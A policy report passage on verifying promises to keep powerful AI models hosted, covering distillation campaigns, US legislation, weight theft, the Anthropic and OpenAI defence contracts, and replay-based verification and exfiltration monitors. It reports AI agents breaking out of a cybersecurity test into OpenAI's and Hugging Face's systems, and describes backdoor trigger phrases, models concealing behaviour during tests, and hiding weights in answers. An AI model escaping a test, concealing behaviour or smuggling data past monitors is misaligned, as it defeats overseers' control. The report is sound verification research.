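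Anthropic has since built software to detect requests for reasoning and coordinated accounts, and says it is working on ways to make answers less useful for training. It also shares technical indicators with other companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that such sharing remained limited in April 2026 because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed them to tell each other.

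Vetting customers may help more. A laboratory that can buy access to Fable through a relay has a harder time getting approved for Mythos, so it has fewer chances to train on the answers that Fable's safeguards block.

### The dispute over Chinese progress

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies NSTM-4, the White House memorandum on distillation. He described coordinated campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memorandum imposed no penalties. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

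On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the advisory as AA26-251A.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, and accused DeepSeek of using versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. CyberScoop adds that Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in June. If both the date and the accusation are right, Moonshot needed very little time, because Fable 5 was on sale for only three days that month.

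The agencies concluded that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They said that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. In any agreement between states, China would therefore have to promise to stop the companies from distilling American models, because a promise that covered only the government would leave them free to continue.

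In May, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had published a detailed reply to the American case. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the United States of a double standard. American researchers built the Alpaca and Vicuna models partly from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. These complaints of hypocrisy are reasonable, but they do not show that Anthropic's accusations are false.

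One of the Fudan examples is also a poor fit. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training the weights of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published, so it did not need to collect answers through false accounts. The centre presents this as an American company distilling a Chinese model.

The centre's technical argument is stronger. DeepSeek has developed ways for a model to handle long texts with less memory and computation, and a laboratory cannot learn to design such a system from Claude's answers. The centre adds that progress increasingly comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But a laboratory can use Claude to set the tasks and grade the attempts, as Anthropic says some did, so this point supports the centre's case less than it seems to.

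It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central it was to any laboratory. The September advisory lists far more models and companies, but a list of the models a laboratory queried does not show how much it gained from them. The best evidence would be a comparison of two versions of the same model, one trained with answers from American models and one without. Only the laboratories could easily make that comparison, and they have little reason to publish the result.

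Both sides also have something to gain. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. It claimed that the Chinese advances that seem to show the controls are failing depend "in significant part" on American models. The Fudan centre wants to show that Chinese developers do not need those models.

Better defences against distillation might provide a partial test. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports Kratsios' prediction that laboratories relying on distillation would find they had built on "fragile foundations". If Chinese models fall further behind after hosts cut off most distillation, he will look right, but if the models keep pace, the Fudan centre will.

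### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill against distillation on 15 April 2026. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the foreign entities that extract capabilities from closed American models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names. A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them, and the president could freeze their property.

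Many critics of the bill support its purpose. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that its definition of an attack relies heavily on companies' terms of service, private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. She also warns that the public list would probably depend on the companies' disclosures, and wants the government to summarize its evidence for each name. Both problems would make it harder to persuade another state that the list was fair.

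The definition of an "entity of concern" also reaches beyond China. In an amendment that Huizenga drafted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026), it includes any foreign person who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack, wherever they are based, so a laboratory in Paris that attempted one could qualify.

The bill has made little visible progress since the committee vote. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $35 million to carry out up to 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Huizenga amendment that the House adopted in July was about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, not AI model theft (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*).

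On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had cleared three chip bills for the final defence package. Eastland did not name the Act among them, and the package's text was not yet public. If the Act is not in the package, its sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in January.

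Congress has not yet settled on a definition of the distillation attacks it wants to forbid. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a separate bill, introduced on 22 October, that would have the government's standards agency work with industry to write one.

Even if the Act passed, its sanctions would come after the distillation. They might deter the next campaign, but they could not recall a model that a laboratory had already trained and published.

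### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including the skills its host had blocked, and can remove its safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
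| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

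For an agreement between rival states, levels 4 and 5 matter most, because a host at level 3 might keep its weights from a criminal gang but lose them to the rival government.

The public knows little about which of RAND's security levels each host has reached. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but it did not claim to stop states that specifically targeted it. These protections are closest to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels as goals for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not show that the company has met them. Hosts also have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

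Hansen cites OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which the company's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident suggests that an attacker with similar tools could get further into a leading host's network than the host expected, though it does not mean that anyone took OpenAI's weights. The House seems to share this concern. In July it adopted an amendment directing the Defense Department to assess whether existing security frameworks protect AI data centres against espionage by other states.

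The size of the weights can give a host more time to notice a theft, provided it limits outgoing traffic. The Fudan centre puts DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, or individual weights, which would fill 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. A thief with an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in under four hours. If the host allowed only ten gigabytes of unexplained traffic to leave each day, the theft would take 160 days. An insider who could carry out a disk would avoid this limit.

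Each additional copy of a model is another target for theft. Customers can buy access to Fable 5 from Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud, so its security depends on more than one company. Competing developers also hold models with similar abilities. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 14%.

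But theft may spread a capability less widely than publication would. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, both to preserve its advantage and to hide the theft. The host's other rivals, and criminals, would still lack the model, but the host's government might wrongly believe that the thief lacked it too.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A hosted capability can also spread without theft if other developers match it and release the weights of their own models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. IAPS, a think tank, had earlier cited an estimate of about eight months for Chinese open-weight models, which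 it attributed to the UK government.

These figures put the gap at less than a year, but they do not prove that it shrank from eight months to four, because they measure different things.

A lead of a few months can still be a large lead in capability. IAPS reports a British estimate that the capabilities of leading models now double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 3.4, and an eight-month lead is a factor of four, up from two at the old rate. Hosts can therefore be further ahead than they used to be, even if each ability stays exclusive for no longer than before.

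The average lag may overstate or understate the real gap. Laboratories that distil coding skills may catch up faster at coding than at biology. An open-weight model may also match a closed one on a published test but do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks, in which case the true gap is wider. But a rival state may have access to better models than its companies publish, so the open-weight lag is an upper limit on how far behind the public is, and a weaker guide to how far behind that state is.

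It is hard to tell how much of DeepSeek's V4 came from distillation and how much from independent work. DeepSeek published a preview of the model on 24 April 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Fudan centre presents V4 as evidence of Chinese innovation, while IAPS says it probably relied on distillation and was reportedly trained on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. Both may be right. Anyone can now build on the published model without contacting an American host, whatever the model's origin.

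The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. If the leading Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights and offered their models only through APIs, the lag could grow quickly. So an American promise to host powerful models would keep their capabilities from spreading for much longer if China made the same promise.

### What a few months are worth

Delay is most useful when defenders have a job they can finish. Suppose a new hosted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and vetted security teams can fix 150 a month. If an open-weight model with the same skill appears after four months, attackers can still exploit the 400 flaws that remain. If it appears after seven months, all 1,000 will have been fixed. The difference between Epoch's estimate and the top of the UK institute's range could therefore matter a great deal to a hospital that uses the software.

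This example is generous to the defenders. Hospitals may take months to install the fixes that software companies publish, and old medical equipment may never get them. Hosting gives these hospitals little protection unless someone uses the delay it provides to replace or disconnect the equipment.

Delay can also help when no complete defence exists. Suppose the harm from misuse is proportional to the ability of the best model anyone can download, and that ability doubles every four months. Delaying each downloadable release by four months would halve the harm at any given moment, and delaying it by eight months would cut the harm to a quarter. But the harm would keep growing, and would reach any given level only four or eight months later.

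A four-month delay is much less reassuring for a weapon that could kill millions and against which there is no defence. If governments did nothing with the time, hosting might do little more than postpone the deaths. The delay would still be worth having if they used it to screen DNA orders, produce a vaccine or agree not to publish such models.

The lag also limits what an inspector can usefully check. If hosts release models evenly through the year and open-weight models catch up after four months, two-thirds of the year's hosted models will already have downloadable equivalents at an annual inspection. With a lag of eight months, the share is one-third. Restrictions on the models that have equivalents would still burden customers but would no longer keep those capabilities from anyone.

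An agreement should therefore update its list of controlled models regularly. The states could test the best open-weight models every two or three months and drop a hosted model from the agreement once an open-weight one could do the same dangerous work. The tests would have to cover that work specifically. Otherwise a state could release a hosted model from control because an open-weight one had matched it at an unrelated task, such as writing essays.

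## Does hosting restrain the host company and its own government?

Account checks, classifiers and logs are meant to control users outside the host company. A rival state would worry at least as much about the company itself, which can use its model without opening an account, and about the company's government, which may run a copy where the company cannot monitor its use.

### Use inside the company

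A log of customers' requests contains nothing about how a developer uses a model before the model has customers. During that period, engineers test the model, have it write code and let it run experiments, all of which they can do on the developer's own machines without using the public API. Anthropic, for example, briefed senior US officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

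A company could log its staff's use of a model as strictly as its customers' use, and many companies probably record some internal use for their own security. But the company decides what that log covers and who can switch it off. Hosts' published retention terms are promises about customers' data. Even Anthropic's tamper-proof log records only when employees read customers' conversations, not when they use Claude themselves. Researchers also sometimes need to turn off the safeguard classifiers to test what a model can do without them.

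A developer's own use of its models can have serious consequences. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking part in a test, outside any customer account. A government could also exploit an agreement that restricted only customers. Its intelligence agency could ask the developer's staff to run the model for it, and the agency would never appear in the customer log.

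### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The best public evidence about government use comes from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic says it has had models on the government's classified networks since June 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic developed for national security work. Anthropic's partners run the platforms the department uses for Claude Gov, so Anthropic does not host it in the sense used here.

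According to the California court, Claude Gov, unlike commercial Claude, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change how it behaves, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

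The contract was the only remaining restraint. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation by an official only if somebody told the company.

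In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. Claude Gov might also refuse a request because of its training, but Anthropic could not add a new refusal after handing the model over.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

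Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions.

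At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said its competitors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and exclude it from the department's work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk.

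The department's concern was reasonable, because an army that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticizes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

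Anthropic had no means of turning Claude Gov off, so any call a commander made to the company during a battle would have been about permission under the contract. Commanders would understandably not want to make such a call. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment.

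### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

OpenAI presented hosting as a way to enforce its red lines. It would supply its models only through the cloud, run the "safety stack" itself, and send engineers with security clearances. It said this arrangement would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. It also claimed that its limits were "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's, because the models would stay in the cloud.

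OpenAI added that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge device", meaning hardware in the field, such as the drone itself. This is only partly convincing. A drone that loses its radio link needs software on board, but while the link holds, a model on a distant server could pick targets from the drone's video and send back instructions. Preventing that would depend on OpenAI's classifiers, its staff and the contract.

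The contract is looser than OpenAI's list of limits. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, which would stop the department from loosening the limits by rewriting its policy. But the contract language OpenAI published ties only the department's weapons directive to a dated version.

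On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI's statement leaves out much of what an inspector would want to know. It does not explain whether OpenAI's staff can read the department's prompts, what happens when a classifier detects a violation, or how long anyone keeps the records. OpenAI may terminate the contract if the department breaks it, but the statement does not mention a way to switch off a model in use. The statement also described a system still being planned. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

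Classified networks make oversight harder. The department's SIPRNet and JWICS networks, which carry secret and top-secret material, are cut off from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. If OpenAI's models run there, a classifier cannot send alerts directly to the company's usual safety team. Someone with a clearance would have to read them on the network, and could not lawfully describe them to the public or a foreign inspector. Even if OpenAI's verification is independent of the department, a rival state would get no evidence it could check for itself.

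Amodei was much harsher, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that apparently leaked to the press and that the government later cited in court. He had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, and the court's summary of the memo includes no technical reason for the charge. OpenAI criticized companies that rely mainly on usage policies to restrain national security customers, which fairly describes Anthropic's approach with Claude Gov.

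If OpenAI's account is accurate, the department accepted more technical oversight from OpenAI than Anthropic had ever had. This suggests the department objected less to a company monitoring its use of the models than to a company setting rules stricter than the law.

### Two courts and two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court struck down one designation. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and it doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

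On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This second law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the developer means well. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

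This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI says it runs and updates classifiers on the department's system, which seems to give it at least as much influence over its product as Anthropic has over its own. The department has not called OpenAI a risk, but a host that wants government contracts now has a reason to build in fewer restrictions. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, it made a related argument that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

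On 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

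The Defense Department has been replacing Claude. In September it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two limits Anthropic was defending when the talks failed.

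The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available during a handover, so this use may not have been against the company's wishes. But if Anthropic had changed its mind, it could not have switched off the copies already in place.

### Who controls each kind of deployment

The table compares three ways to supply a government with a model. The classified-cloud row follows OpenAI's description of its agreement.

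| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who reads the logs | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | The developer, and sometimes a cloud company | The host, unless the customer keeps them | The developer or cloud company, within hours |
| Classified cloud run with the provider | Probably the provider or its cloud partner | The government, and perhaps the provider's cleared staff | The government; the provider can at least end the contract |
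| Weights on government or field hardware | The government or its contractor | The government, if it keeps any | The government |

Claude Gov ran on partners' cloud platforms, but Anthropic had about as little control over it as if the weights had been on the government's own hardware. Cloud hosting is therefore a poor indicator of whether a developer can restrain a government. An inspector would need to know who operates the servers, who receives the alerts and who can cut off access.

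Model weights on field hardware are the hardest to control. A drone may have no connection for sending logs, and an enemy might capture it with the model inside.

Control can also be one-sided. The government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic had no comparable power over the government's copies of Claude Gov.

### What a rival would want in writing

Neither company's agreement was meant to reassure a foreign government, and neither would offer much reassurance. The limits on surveillance protect Americans. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and its policy for the department allowed offensive hacking. Nothing in these limits would prevent Claude from helping American hackers break into a ministry in Beijing. The limits on autonomous weapons would matter more to a foreign army, but OpenAI's limit depends partly on the department's own policy.

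A commitment between states would therefore have to list forbidden uses in fixed terms. A commitment that allows "all lawful purposes" would do little to reassure a rival, because a state can change its own laws and much of what the rival fears is probably already legal.

Logging would also have to cover every running copy of a model, including copies in testing and copies that only the developer's staff can use. The simplest rule would send employees' requests through the same logging system as customers' requests. Tests without classifiers could continue, but the company would record who ordered each one and why. The people running the tests should not be able to delete these records.

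The commitment should also specify who can refuse a government's request. If the host can refuse, the state must promise not to punish it for doing so. Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and few companies would take that risk for a foreign power. Courts may offer little help in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that when the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation earlier in the year, it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A government office that does not depend on military contracts might refuse more freely, though it would still belong to the same state.

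Governments may well reject all this for their armed forces. They could then openly exempt military use and promise only to keep dangerous models hosted for everyone else. China might still value such a promise from the US, since a terrorist with a biological weapon would threaten both countries. But China would have no reason to treat the promise as a limit on the US military.

An exemption for military copies could also hide other work. A company could use an exempt copy for work it did not want to log, or let a ministry share one with civilian customers. To limit this, the state would have to declare how many exempt copies exist, keep them on separate machines and register a fingerprint of each one's weights. A military might refuse even that, because a rival could use the number of copies to estimate roughly how heavily the military relied on AI.

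## What would a state have to prove, and which tools could prove it?

An inspector cannot check a promise to keep powerful models hosted until someone specifies what the promise involves. It covers files, software, customers and records, and evidence about one of these reveals little about the others. Even after declaring which models are covered, where it stores their weights and how many military copies it has exempted, a state would have to prove six claims.

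| Claim | Evidence | Tool | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights exist only at declared sites | A list of copies with their fingerprints; outgoing traffic | Site visits, and limits on what answers can carry | A copy nobody declared |
| The host serves the declared model | Requests, answers and random seeds | Replay verification, cryptographic proofs or sealed chips | Another model that answers unlogged requests |
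| The safeguards are on | Classifier versions and results | Rerunning the classifiers on logged requests | Hidden behaviour that no test triggers |
| The host refuses excluded customers | Identity checks, ownership papers and payments | Sampling customer files | Relays and borrowed identities |
| The host registers every altered version | Fingerprints and training records | Matching answers to registered versions | Versions used off the record |
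| The log contains all use | Sealed logs, traffic and electricity use | Network taps and power meters | Small uses, and use at secret sites |

An inspector must check both that a state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews. Most of the available tools examine what the host hands over, so they are much better at finding false records than missing ones.

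### Running an answer again

Replay verification tests whether the declared model really wrote a recorded answer. It has five steps:

1. The host declares a fingerprint of the model's weights, along with the software and settings it uses to run the model.
2. For each request, the host records the full text that reached the model (including any instructions hidden from the customer), the answer and the random seed.
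3. The inspector picks some of these records at random.
4. A machine the inspector trusts loads the declared weights and works out which token it would have chosen at each position in the answer.
5. The inspector compares these tokens with the recorded ones, allows for small numerical differences and investigates anything larger.

A language model scores every possible next token, and the software commonly adds a random amount to each score before picking the token with the highest total. The seed is a number from which a computer can generate the same random amounts again, which makes the comparison possible. The host should not choose the seed, because it could try thousands and keep the one that produced the answer it liked. The customer could supply it instead.

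Two machines sometimes produce different outputs even with the same seed. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order changes with the type of chip and the number of requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, although the software added no randomness.

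The Token-DiFR method measures the size of each disagreement. Each token's total is x + Tg, where x is its score, g is its random amount and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At each position, the trusted machine finds the highest total and subtracts the total of the token in the host's record. This gap is zero if the two machines chose the same token.

Suppose the trusted machine gives "car" a total of 5.31 and "truck" 5.30. If the host's record contains "truck", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If the record contains "banana", with a total of 1.30, the gap is 4.01, and tampering or a different model is much more likely. One gap proves little, so the inspector averages the gaps over hundreds of tokens and compares the average with a limit based on honest runs.

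In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could detect within 300 tokens that a host had compressed a model's weights to four bits each, which saves memory but can make the model worse. Its AUC, the probability that a detector scores a dishonest sample as more suspicious than an honest one, was above 0.999. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A test that can tell a compressed copy of a model from the original should have little trouble detecting an entirely different model, which would concern a rival state much more than compression. Subtler changes are harder to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected every change the researchers tried within a few thousand tokens, including a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had difficulty detecting this rise when the honest runs came from two types of Nvidia chip, because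 the two types produced different results. Such differences might also hide very light fine-tuning. An agreement could reduce the problem by fixing which chips and software a host uses, though this would slow upgrades.

The host can also save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A second method, Activation-DiFR, uses such fingerprints to detect four-bit compression from just two tokens. However, a dishonest host could write the text itself, run the declared model over it and save genuine fingerprints, so the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it.

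Replay takes little computing. The trusted machine processes the recorded answer in a single pass rather than generating a new one, because a new answer would drift away from the original after the first disagreement. Machines typically process three to five times as many tokens per second as they generate. If replay takes a quarter of the original computing, an inspector who replays 1% of a host's traffic adds 0.25% to the computing that traffic required.

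Hosts also have their own reasons to install such a system. Karvonen and colleagues mention that Anthropic failed for weeks to notice a bug that made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

Access to the weights is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the trusted machine needs them and no host will hand them to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, though each cluster would hold another copy of the weights for thieves to target.

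### Safeguards, customers and altered versions

An inspector can also rerun the safeguard classifiers on the same sample of requests. If the declared classifier blocks a request on the trusted machine but the log shows that the host answered it, somebody had switched off or replaced the classifier. With replay, a host cannot behave well only on requests it recognizes as tests, because the inspector chooses the sample after the host has handled the requests.

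Replay cannot reveal a fault in the declared model itself. For example, a developer might train a model to stop refusing requests when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The replayed answers would still match the recorded ones, and an inspector who did not know the phrase could test the model for years without discovering the fault.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's outputs can never rule out such hidden properties, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without it. They want inspectors to also examine the model's internal calculations. They cite a study in which simple detectors caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But those detectors needed access to the model's internals, which independent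 inspectors do not usually get. They also accept that methods for examining internals are not yet mature enough to settle whether a model has hidden properties.

Checking customers is more like ordinary auditing. An inspector can sample customer files, look up the owners in company registers and compare names with payments. This would probably catch a host that sold openly to a listed weapons institute, but would probably miss the institute's engineers if they connected through a relay.

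For altered versions, the inspector can combine replay with the register. Each sampled answer should match one of the registered versions, and an answer that matches none suggests the host is running something it did not declare. The inspector may also want to confirm that a version came from the training file listed in its register entry.

Cryptographers are working on proofs of training that could help with this. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), preparing a model and proving a single 512-token challenge took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning usually involves far more text than that, so a host could probably run only spot checks.

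### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a host's server can hide the weights in answers to customers instead of sending them out as one suspicious file. For instance, the thief can have the server choose between two equally good words, one of which means 1 and the other 0. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and puts the weights back together.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to limit how fast a thief can smuggle out weights hidden in a model's output. If the model and the seed determine almost every token, the thief has few choices in which to hide data. In the paper's experiments, honest runs could differ on only about 2% of tokens, usually between two candidates. A choice between two tokens carries one bit, so by this simplified estimate the thief could send about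 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with 17 bits if free to choose any of 128,000 tokens.

The measured limit is looser because it counts every token the detector would accept. The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the data they could otherwise have sent, while flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. Stealing 1 terabyte of weights from a host that sends out 1 terabyte of traffic a day would therefore take over 200 days instead of about one.

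This is an upper limit on the leak, so a real theft would probably take longer. But a thief who accepted a compressed copy a quarter of the size could finish in about 50 days. The most capable models are also much larger than those in the tests, but when Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's API thousands of requests with fixed seeds, repeated answers differed at only a few positions. This suggests that large commercial services may not be much noisier.

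The calculation assumes that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a signal hidden in the timing of the answers, and has not gained access to the machine that does the checking. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as a way to move from the third of RAND's security levels towards the fourth. It therefore helps an honest host protect its weights from foreign spies, but it would not stop a state from breaking its own promise by carrying the weights out of the building on a disk.

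The 2025 paper also left open when a host should raise the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr studied this question in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026). They found at least one mismatched token in 41 to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model, so investigating every mismatch would be impractical for a host.

Their monitor instead adds up evidence across replies, like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next reply will contain a suspicious mismatch, one too large for rounding to explain easily. Suppose 10% of honest replies contain one, and a suspicious reply multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8 while a clean reply multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the gambler should gain nothing on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. But if a thief makes half the replies suspicious, the $1 will typically grow to $200 after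 about 13 replies, and the monitor raises the alarm. The chance that an honest host ever triggers it is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the requests and software stay much the same.

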